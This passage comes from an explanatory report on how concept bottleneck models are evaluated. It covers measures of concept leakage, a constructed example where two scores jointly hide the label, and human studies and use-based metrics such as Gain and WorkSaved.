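The low figures for birds are also hard to interpret. The true attributes predict the species so well that a model needs to be very accurate to produce a positive gap, and no model here had an F1 above 0.69. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier can miss information present in a more complicated form.

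### Training a model to leak less

The scores can also be used as a training target. Moreau and colleagues first examined a jointly trained CBM that sorts news articles into sport, music, food and technology using 195 concepts. Concepts that the model detected poorly had more task leakage than the others, and concepts with a high CTL tended to have a high ICL too. The researchers suspected that reducing one kind of leakage would also reduce the other.

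Moreau and colleagues therefore added a penalty for CTL to the training objective. Mutual information is usually hard to optimise because common estimates sort the scores into bins, so they fitted smooth curves to the scores instead. They also replaced the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for the effect of each concept on each class, since a head that is too simple can encourage leakage.

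In one comparison, the penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell substantially, though the penalty did not target it. The more flexible head halved the concept error and reduced task leakage by 30%. The scores for "athletic performance" show the effect. Early in training, the model gave clearly different scores to articles about food, music and technology, although the concept should be equally irrelevant to all three. Later, the three distributions became almost identical.

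The full model, f-CBM, usually had the lowest leakage of the models tested, but this comparison is partly circular because the researchers trained it to reduce CTL and then judged it by CTL. The tests in which they corrected the model's concepts provide more independent evidence. On the news data, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as they corrected more concepts.

The link between detection and leakage also has exceptions. On another set of news articles, an independently trained model had one of the lowest concept errors but a CTL of 0.922, by far the highest in the study. In the bird test, the larger version of f-CBM leaked more than the independent model (0.045 compared with 0.025), although it was also much more accurate. That test used only 15 species and paired each picture with text generated from the bird's attributes, so the model could get many of the concepts from the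 text instead of the picture.

### A secret shared by two scores

A model's concept scores can contain hidden information that neither CTL nor ICL detects. In another example constructed for this report, the label $h$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two concepts are each present half the time, independently of each other, and together give no information about $h$. The encoder still recognises $h$ in the picture.

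Each concept score is 0.1 if the concept is absent and 0.6 if it is present. The encoder can mark a score by adding 0.3 to it. It marks the first score if a random bit $r$, taken for example from noise in one pixel, is 1. It marks the second if $r$ and $h$ differ ($r \text{ XOR } h$). The head outputs 1 if exactly one score is marked and 0 otherwise.

Task accuracy and concept accuracy are both 100%. The concept predictions are correct because 0.1 and 0.4 are below the threshold of 0.5, while 0.6 and 0.9 are above it. The label can be worked out from the marks only by comparing the two. Each mark on its own is random and gives no information about the label or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero.

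| Measure | OR model | XOR model |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.308 | 0 |
| ICL | 0.408 | 0 |
| Oracle impurity score | 0.375 | 0 |
| LEAK | 1 or 0, depending on the order | 0 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $S_{int}$ | 0.25 | 0 |

LEAK misses the hidden label because its classifier is linear. Neither score nor any weighted sum of the two is correlated with the label, so with enough data the classifier learns nothing about it. NIS does consider scores jointly, but it measures only information about the listed concepts, and $h$ isn't one of them. If the developer had listed $h$ as a third concept with its own exact score, NIS could detect it from the first two scores together, while CTL and ICL would still be zero.

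Perhaps most surprisingly, $S_{int}$ is 0. Replacing the scores with true concept values erases the marks and lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. But a fresh head trained on the true concepts also gets 50%, because they are useless for this task, so the subtraction hides the drop. The ordinary intervention curve would show it.

The measure proposed by Makonnen and colleagues is the only one that detects the full bit and the only one that gives 0 for the OR model. Using it alongside CTL would therefore catch both examples.

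Ordinary training does not particularly encourage such a scheme, since it is easier to put the information in one score. A penalty on CTL does encourage it, because the penalty discourages information in single scores but not information shared between several. There is no sign that this happened in f-CBM, but measuring its scores jointly would be a sensible check.

### What counts as zero leakage

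All these measures need true concept labels, and the labels determine what counts as leakage. Moreau and colleagues took most of their labels from models that compare pictures and text with a phrase. If such a model gives every article from the sports pages a higher value for "athletic performance", whatever the article describes, the supposedly true labels already contain information about the class. A CBM that copies those labels has a CTL of zero, even though its concept scores contain the same information.

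CTL can also be high when nothing has leaked. Suppose the score for $c_1$ in the OR example were pure noise. It would contain no information about the label, while the true concept contains 0.311 bits. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, the CTL for that concept would be $0.311/0.811 = 0.384$. This value correctly indicates that the score doesn't match the concept, but the mismatch isn't leakage. The version that Moreau and colleagues report counts only an excess, so it gives 0. For training, they also penalise a shortfall, which discourages the model from losing information that the concept should contain.

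Measures with the same name can also differ. Debole and colleagues compute the OIS from a different kind of table and leave out the square root, so their values cannot be compared with those of Parisini and colleagues.

### When is leakage an acceptable price?

Leakage does the most harm to people who read or edit individual scores. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread), which are correlated but have separate clinical definitions. If the score for grade also contains information about stage, a doctor may count the same evidence twice. If she corrects the grade, she may also erase the model's information about the stage.

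Someone who needs only the final answer might accept the leakage. When the list of concepts was incomplete, soft models with a low $\lambda$ were about as accurate as models with the full list, because the scores carried the missing information. Models with a high $\lambda$ leaked less but were less accurate. Interconcept leakage may also help when a model detects one concept badly, since the model can recover that concept from the score for another.

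Debole and colleagues also say it is unclear whether developers should always avoid leakage. Parisini and colleagues accept that some leakage may be tolerable, particularly at a high $\lambda$, where the model may depend mainly on the concepts themselves. They also softened their verdict on CEMs. An earlier version of their paper had a section called "CEMs are not interpretable", while the current version says CEMs may be ill-suited to high-risk applications.

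Leakage is easier to accept if the user knows about it. The separate values of $\text{CTL}_i$ are useful because leakage is often uneven across concepts. A developer could warn a radiologist that the model's spur scores contain other information while its scores for joint-space narrowing do not, and the radiologist could then avoid editing the spur scores.

### Leakage, detection and the head

Leakage scores are mainly evidence about what a concept score means, and provide little evidence about whether the model detects the concept. For example, a bird model that looks up attributes by species can reproduce the species-level labels exactly, and every leakage measure in this section would then be zero.

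CTL and ICL also don't show whether the head uses the hidden information. Suppose the OR model got a new head that rounds both scores before applying the OR rule. The hidden difference between 0.1 and 0.4 would then have no effect, and the display of rounded concepts would describe the calculation correctly. CTL would still be 0.308 and ICL 0.408, because both are computed without the head.

For soft scores, a developer can test whether the head depends on such differences by rounding the model's own scores, without correcting them, and counting how many answers change. Rounding changes a quarter of the original OR model's answers and none with the new head. In the XOR model, rounding removes the marks, and accuracy falls to 50%. Some answers may change only because the head was never trained on exact zeros and ones. If no answers change, the hidden differences did not affect the answers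 on those inputs, though the encoder's mistakes could still carry information that survives rounding.

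## Do better scores mean that people understand or use the model better?

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted computed proxies mainly where experiments with people had already validated them, but few researchers run such experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a human study of some kind. A keyword search can miss studies that use other words, but even if this one missed nine out of ten, the share would be only about 7%.

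*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that concept explanations help people as very limited, citing the survey by Poeta and colleagues. Participants in earlier studies generally found such explanations informative, easy to interpret and helpful for predicting a model's output, but most of those studies did not check whether people made better decisions.

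### The limit of 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 crowdworkers pictures of scenes such as bedrooms. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, as in a CBM with a linear head. Participants saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were in the picture. The interface used their marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and participants guessed which one the model had predicted. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

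| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction for each participant in the concept groups is the scene that scores highest given the concepts they marked. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used only pictures for which the true concepts lead to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. A computed test of the explanation on these pictures would have found no errors, yet people using the explanation got the model's answer wrong more than a third of the time. The small lead over example pictures is uncertain because individual scores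 varied widely.

Longer lists slowed people down and made them miss more concepts, but people predicted the model's output about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8. The limit of 32 comes mostly from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw what percentage of the model's predictions an explanation of each size got right, and chose the size they liked best. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Some wrote that fewer concepts were always better. Others chose the most correct explanation they could tolerate, or stopped where extra concepts made the explanation little more correct.

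A maximum of 32 concepts is a reasonable design guideline, but it isn't a measured limit of human ability, because nobody tried the recognition task with more. People might also accept longer lists if these were much more correct, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that a developer looking for faults might tolerate more complexity than a layperson. Still, most of these participants wanted far fewer concepts than the 112 attributes of the standard bird model.

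### Emails and sparrows

A person can learn to predict a model's answers without making better decisions herself. Bogani and colleagues measured decisions directly in two online experiments with 705 people after exclusions. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one experiment and decided which of two sparrow species a picture showed in the other. The CBM for each task had a linear head and six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant saw ten items. The model classified eight of them correctly, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

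The researchers assigned participants at random to four kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better on both tasks with either concept display than with no support. With the bare label, they did reliably better only on the emails. But the differences between the concept displays and the bare label were not statistically significant on either task. Most of the improvement could have come from seeing the model's answer, with little or no help from the explanation.

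The clearest sign that the concepts themselves helped came when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Helping people notice when a model is wrong is one of the main purposes of an explanation, but the corresponding difference on the sparrows was not significant.

People who could edit concepts changed those the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "operational tone" is present, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of these people never edited a concept. When the researchers left them out, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% on the sparrows, just significantly above the label-only group ($p = 0.049$),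 but leaving them out made no difference on the emails.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and actively use the controls. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The evidence for active use is also weaker than a randomised comparison, because people who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with, while the label-only group still included its careless members. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since removing the inactive participants did not help on the emails.

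The conditions also favoured a CBM. The team checked by hand that every concept was visible in the sparrow pictures, so participants never had to interpret "striped chest" for a bird photographed from behind.

### Clinicians who correct the concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real corrections help as much as simulated ones. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each examined ten pictures to distinguish malignant melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. A CBM suggested a diagnosis and displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its score.

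The model was right about 70% of these pictures and the clinicians about 78%. The seven clinicians who used the sliders scored 78.6%, and the five who didn't use them scored 78.0%. No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped the clinicians.

The clinicians' edits generally left the concept scores as accurate as before or more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Koh and colleagues, by contrast, obtained steep curves by looking up true values. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relies on different concepts from the ones clinicians consider important. In 45 of the 93 edits, the clinicians also moved a concept's slider to an intermediate value or moved it more than once, apparently to see how the model would react, and a test that only fills in true values doesn't include this kind of experimenting.

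The researchers also checked whether clinicians trusted the model too much. Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the pictures where they made no edits and on 66% of those where they made some. Since the model was right only 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues take the 82% as a sign of too much trust, and suggest that using the sliders helped people judge the model more realistically. But the clinicians may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

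Corrections have worked better elsewhere. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system for recommending documents, in which users' edits to the concepts improved recommendations by 20% to 47%. In another study, people removed misleading concepts from a model after its data had changed. Their edits worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than retraining the model. Users' edits give a recommendation system information it lacks because users know their own interests, whereas a clinician working from the same image as the model may have less to add.

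### Scores and human results for the same models

To validate a proxy, researchers need to compute it for several models and test how well people do with each one. Furby and colleagues did this on a small scale with 104 laypeople who played Blackjack. A larger group of CBMs would have been ideal, but the study had only two, and the researchers deliberately made one less accurate by training it on cards in a different style. They measured players' accuracy as the share of moves that matched a standard strategy guide.

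| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's concept accuracy | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Model's task accuracy | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Players who saw the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Players who also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

People played better with the model that had the better scores. But that model also gave much better advice, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether its more accurate concepts made a difference. Seeing the concepts did improve play ($p = 0.042$ in a one-tailed test), although each group had only about 13 people. People who edited concepts did not play significantly better than those who didn't.

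The players also rated the quality of the explanations in a questionnaire. The group that saw only the more accurate model's suggested moves gave a rating of 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that had both concepts and sliders. People may therefore give a favourable rating even when they have received no explanation.

*Clarity* compares scores with human judgements for eight models. Its metric is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

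$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

where $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive for a typical picture, $P$ is the share of active concepts that are really present (concept precision), and $A$ is task accuracy. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its components is low. For example, one CLIP-based bird model had a task accuracy of 83.2% and a sparsity of 0.837, but its concept precision of 0.153 brought its Clarity down to 0.33.

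In the human study, 50 participants each judged 30 examples. For each example, they saw the active concepts and how much each had contributed, and rated how likely the model was to have classified the bird correctly, from −2 (almost certainly wrong) to 2 (almost certainly right). A model's trust score was its average rating.

| Measure | Correlation with trust across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
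| Concept precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Task accuracy | −0.47 (not significant) |

The correlation of 0.97 does not give proxies the validation they need, because trust here means believing that the model is right, and models that were right more often received, if anything, lower ratings. The participants were evidently responding to how sensible the concepts looked, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding. A better test would be whether they gave higher ratings to a model's correct answers than to its mistakes.

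The eight models also came from two different families. Those trained on human concept labels had an average trust score of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56. Those that relied on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two families will correlate strongly with trust, even if it ranks the models badly within each family. The experiment also doesn't support including sparsity in the formula, because the correlation was just as high without it.

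None of these studies compared leakage, completeness or intervention effectiveness with the quality of people's decisions across a set of models, so it is still an assumption that better scores on these proxies benefit people.

### Can a program judge whether a concept is readable?

Some automatic scores are designed to predict people's judgements directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied concepts inside language models in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. A concept here is a pattern of internal activity that may not have a name yet. They mainly used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards. Some of their concepts were single neurons, and others came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into patterns, only a few of which are active at a time.

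Their readability score rests on the idea that a concept is easier to understand if the words associated with it have similar meanings. "North", "south" and "west" suggest an obvious concept, whereas "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" do not. For each concept, a program collects the words that activate it most strongly and represents each word $i$ as a vector $e_i$. It then measures how similar the words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

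$$\frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

A second version uses the words the language model becomes more likely to produce when the concept is active. Three people rated the same concepts from 1 to 5 on both the input and output words. The table shows Kendall's correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank each pair of concepts. If there are no ties, a value of 0.56 means that both sets rank 78% of the pairs in the same order.

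| Comparison | Input words | Output words |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater with another | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity with the human ratings | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| A score based on GPT-4 with the human ratings | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The cosine score is a useful approximation, but it matched people's judgments less closely than people agreed with each other. Li and colleagues recommend it as a cheap substitute for human judgment when there are many concepts to evaluate, but they still want people involved in more rigorous evaluations. The GPT-4 score cost about a dollar per concept and varied too much between repeated measurements.

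They measured faithfulness separately, by removing a concept from the model's internal activity and recording how much the output changed. If $h$ is the activity and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, the edited activity is

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

For instance, removing the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $v = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The faithfulness measures correlated with each other at around 0.5, but with the automatic readability scores at only 0 to 0.3. A readable concept was therefore not much more likely than an obscure one to matter to the model's output.

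Li and colleagues did not compare the faithfulness measures with human ratings. Such a comparison would probably show little, because people can tell whether a list of words makes sense to them, but not whether the model relies on the pattern behind it.

### Why researchers still use proxies

Human studies are hard to run at scale. Bogani and colleagues collected data from 952 people to test two models, and excluded 247 of them for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab. A team that wants to compare dozens of training settings cannot run an experiment of that size for each one. Human raters also see only a small sample of the evidence, usually at most 20 text samples per concept according to Li and colleagues, whose automatic score uses more than 2,000.

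In a small study, a few people can dominate the results. Two of the 12 clinicians in the dermatology study made almost 60 of the 93 edits. The interface also affects results, so a disappointing result can come from a poor display rather than a poor model. The clinicians who also had saliency maps made 11 edits, while those without them made 82, although the model and all its computed scores were the same. Bogani and colleagues criticise the Blackjack experiment for using continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts, which may have confused the players.

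Human responses can also mislead, especially when researchers measure trust. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 healthcare professionals, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that high confidence scores from an AI system increased trust but led people to rely on it too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) report that increasing the level of explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

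The opposite can also happen. In the sparrow experiment, people who edited concepts were more accurate than the label-only group but less likely to say the system could outperform a novice, probably because they had noticed its mistakes. A developer who chose models by trust ratings would have counted their lower trust against the editable display.

These problems justify using proxies when a claim is about the model itself. For example, people could be satisfied with the OR model's display even though it is false. But no computed test can show that a radiologist will notice a wrong bone spur score, correct it and reach a better diagnosis.

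## What changes when a model is judged by a stated use?

Researchers can name a use first and measure how well the model serves it, instead of looking for a score that stands in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation does this in full, with real users and the real task. Skirzyński and colleagues built a version for CBMs that specifies the use but simulates the user with a program. They chose two uses. In decision support, an expert checks the model's concepts before the model gives its answer. In automation, the model handles routine cases alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person.

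The researchers made their own data because the usual datasets suit neither purpose. Of the ten most common datasets in their survey, six have concept labels with annotator errors or uncertainty, five have concept values that nobody recorded, and eight have concepts that are partly subjective. They could not check the knee labels for errors. The bird dataset has all three problems. When a CBM does badly on such data, the cause may be the model or the labels. With artificial data, the researchers know the true rule and can change one thing at a time.

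### Gain over a black box

For decision support, Skirzyński and colleagues define

$$\text{Gain} = P\big(f(\tilde{c}) = y\big) - P\big(b(x) = y\big)$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the list of concept scores after the user's corrections, $f$ is the head, and $b$ is a black-box network that predicts the label straight from the picture. An intervention curve shows whether corrections improve a CBM. Gain is a harder test, because a CBM can improve a great deal and still be less accurate than the network it was meant to replace.

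The task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two equally common types, Glorps and Drents. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. Subtracting 16.5 from the total gives a score $s$, and the robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2s)$. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also has knees, it scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent.

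The pictures are 32 pixels wide, and the model's knee detector does no better than chance. The simulated user looks at a robot only if, according to the model's own probabilities, correcting some of the robot's concepts has more than a 20% chance of changing the answer. The table shows the CBM's accuracy with three lists of concepts, before and after the user corrects every concept of the selected robots. The black-box model's accuracy is 88%.

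| Concept list | No corrections | True values | Expert, 80% accurate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Concepts found from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the CBM has a Gain of about 4 points. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first correction, which takes it to 91.8%. The first list omits elbows, so even perfect corrections cannot reach the 99% that a model with every feature would get.

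The second list imitates annotators who write down what they see in a limited sample. The training pictures show six of the ten kinds of feet, so the list has a separate concept for each of the six and no general concept of pointy feet. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have feet of a kind not on the list. All six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for these robots, so the head gets no information about whether their feet are pointy. After full correction, the CBM classifies 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Correction cannot add a concept that is missing from the list, and high concept accuracy would not show that one is missing.

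Designs that let through information beyond the listed concepts did not beat the black box either. In a CEM, the vectors for the six concepts describing feet contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the shape with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%, depending on the training run, so the CEM's own head was unlikely to be able to use this information. Another design, ECBM, had almost no leakage as measured by CTL and ICL, but only because it predicts the type directly from the image until someone corrects a concept.

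### Correcting a model with its own answers

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to avoid paying annotators. It shows a label-free CBM whose concept labels came from CLIP. True corrections lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to guessing.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. The program set a concept to present if the model gave it a probability above 0.5, and to absent otherwise. A person reading the list of concepts would see no change, but in a label-free CBM these corrections change the input to the head, because each one replaces the exact score with the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's training scores. The next table gives the change in accuracy on the robots the program corrected, averaged over limits of one, three and all concepts.

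| Concept list | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Concepts found from a sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

About three quarters of the fall with CLIP's labels, and all of it with the last two lists, happens without any concept switching between present and absent. The head must therefore have relied on differences between scores that a reader would treat as the same answer, as it does in the OR model. The researchers conclude that these models depend on leakage.

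That is the most likely explanation, though the control can't rule out others. Rounding also removes the detector's degree of confidence, which is legitimate information about the concept. The head may also perform poorly on a list of extreme values unlike anything in its training. Whatever the cause, the model gets worse as soon as a user intervenes.

The pattern also appeared on real pictures. For skin lesions, full correction raised the accuracy of a CBM with clinicians' concepts from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. For 25 bird species with the original per-image labels, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for a CBM with human labels but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free one. The bird figures come from a single training run.

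The bird result also shows a drawback of judging models by accuracy in use. The label-free model without any corrections is more accurate than the other model after someone has filled in all 312 attributes. Anyone who cared only about the final answer would choose the label-free model and tell users not to correct its concepts, so the concepts would serve no purpose.

### Who makes the corrections

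The simulated expert and the language model were equally accurate overall, at about 80%. On the two lists with true labels, the expert recovered 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, while the language model recovered 11%. The difference comes almost entirely from the knees, where the expert is right 80% of the time by design and the language model was right half the time.

Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and changing nothing else. With the first list and at most one correction, the CBM had reached 88.6% accuracy with the expert and 83.9% with the language model. After the swap, it reached 84.0% and 88.5%. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might identify the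 knees correctly. But an average over all concepts would still hide an error on the most important one, whether a person or a program made it.

This result is also a reason to doubt the simulated expert, whose mistakes are spread evenly across concepts. Real people probably make most of their mistakes on the concepts that are hard to see, as the language model did. The positive Gain also depends on a user who never makes mistakes. Even with evenly spread mistakes, the simulated expert only brought the CBM level with the black box, at 88.6% with one correction against 88%. Accuracy dropped to 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept, presumably because it overwrote many scores that were already right.

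Another experiment shows how a sensible-looking constraint can remove most of the benefit of corrections. Developers sometimes fix the sign of a weight in the head to match what experts believe. The researchers did not allow the weight for knees to be negative, and training set it to zero. A developer might well choose this constraint, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector cannot find them. The constrained model was right on 91.5% of the training data, compared with 93.0% without the constraint. On test pictures without corrections, it was more accurate than the original because it ignored a useless detector. But correcting every concept improved it by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original, which ended up more accurate. A developer who compared task accuracy on the test pictures before correction would therefore have chosen the wrong model for this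 use.

These evaluations still involve no people. The robots are artificial and the user is a program. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their absolute figures may be too optimistic for real tasks, and they intend the benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them.

Gain also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the model. The version of the OR model whose head adds its two scores is right before and after every correction, so its Gain over a black box that is right 90% of the time is 10 points, however much its scores leak. If the black box improves to 100%, the Gain drops to zero, although the CBM and its explanations haven't changed.

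### Work saved on Sudoku boards

In the automation task, the model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are the rules that each row, column and block must contain every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The model has to be right on 99% of the boards it labels, so it passes a board to a person when its probability is not close enough to 0 or 1. The person may then check a few of the rules and let the model try again. The measure is

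$$\text{WorkSaved} = P(\text{the model labels the board}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{rules checked by the person}}{27}\right].$$

The table gives the results for an ordinary CBM. Its columns differ only because of the cost of checking.

| Rules checked per doubtful board | Boards the model labels | Cost of checking | WorkSaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0 | 79.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 0.8 points | 81.0% |
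| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 2.1 points | 81.9% |
| Up to 27 | 88.5% | 14.0 points | 74.5% |

An intervention curve would show steady improvement down the second column, but WorkSaved peaks at three checks and then falls. The figures vary so much between training runs that this fall may be due to chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues relaxed the accuracy target to 95% or 90%, extra checks no longer reduced WorkSaved.

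The head causes part of the problem. Even with all 27 concepts set to their true values, it gave boards that break two rules an average 0.89 probability of being valid. A person who saw two broken rules would know the board was invalid. About 42% of the doubtful boards therefore stayed doubtful however many rules the person checked. A developer who knows the rule can write it into the head instead of training the head, which also protects the model from wrong labels. In a test with 30% of the training labels flipped, a learned head lost about 5 points of accuracy and the black box lost about 20, while the written rule lost none.

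WorkSaved is sensitive to small errors in the concepts. When the pictures were blurrier, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and WorkSaved without any checks fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

The black box labelled only 2.6% of the boards at the same target. The comparison favours the CBM, which learned from 27 concept labels per board as well as the final label, while the black box learned from the final label alone. There were only 600 training boards, and a black box trained on many more might have done much better.

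### What is an explanation worth for a decision?

Gain weights every mistake equally, but a missed tumour and an unnecessary biopsy do different amounts of harm. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, let the researcher specify the possible states of the world, the available actions and the payoff for each combination. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not ordering one is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

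Suppose that amount is 0.5 and half of the patients have the disease (the second figure is invented). Without any information, either choice is worth 0.5 on average. A physician who always knew the truth would get 1 for the patients with the disease and 0.5 for the others, or 0.75 on average. So no explanation can raise a physician's average above 0.75.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

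- The theoretic value is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, where $R_X$ is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees the input, and $R_\varnothing$ the payoff of one who knows only how common each state is.
- The human-complementary value is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $R_{A^H}$ is what an ideal reasoner could earn from seeing only the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information people have not yet used.
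- The behavioural value is the average payoff of people who receive the explanation minus that of people who don't.

The first quantity doesn't depend on the explanation. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction provably adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such explanations can help only people who fail to extract everything from the input, so a researcher should first check that people have room to improve on the task.

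They applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information. Heatmaps of important words raised accuracy by 10 points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They were already using most of what the explanations could tell them, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point. The team says the calculation would have predicted this failure, although they did it after they knew the results.

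The first experiment also included heatmaps that highlighted random words. These raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap with those for the real heatmaps. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. A large behavioural value does not show that an explanation is faithful. The result also suggests that Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which helped people with highlights unrelated to its reasoning, is fairly realistic.

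None of these experiments used a CBM, but the method would suit one. A hospital could compare radiologists' decisions when they see only the knee model's grade with their decisions when they also see its ten findings. In a third demonstration, Guo and colleagues replaced human participants with the language model Qwen3-14B, which had to tell whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. Giving Qwen3-14B the classifier's five most important internal patterns raised its accuracy by 4 points, but a human auditor may use such information differently.

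### What should a claim about interpretability have to survive?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They argue that a method should beat the ordinary alternatives, and that if it claims to help people decide, experiments should show that they decide better. They also ask for realistic settings and non-synthetic data. Gain meets the demand for a comparison with ordinary alternatives because it compares a CBM with a black box. The robot benchmark uses synthetic data in an unrealistic setting and does not show that people decide better.

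Orgad and colleagues cite the main objection, which comes from David Bau. He defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. They accept this for exploratory work and do not ask every study to have an immediate use. The objection has less force for CBMs, whose advocates have promised from the start that experts could correct the models.

Stating a use for a model does not settle whether its explanation is true. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a standard for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that a claim about what happens inside a model should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning it holds across training runs and for unfamiliar inputs; and predictive, meaning researchers can use it to anticipate failures nobody has seen yet.

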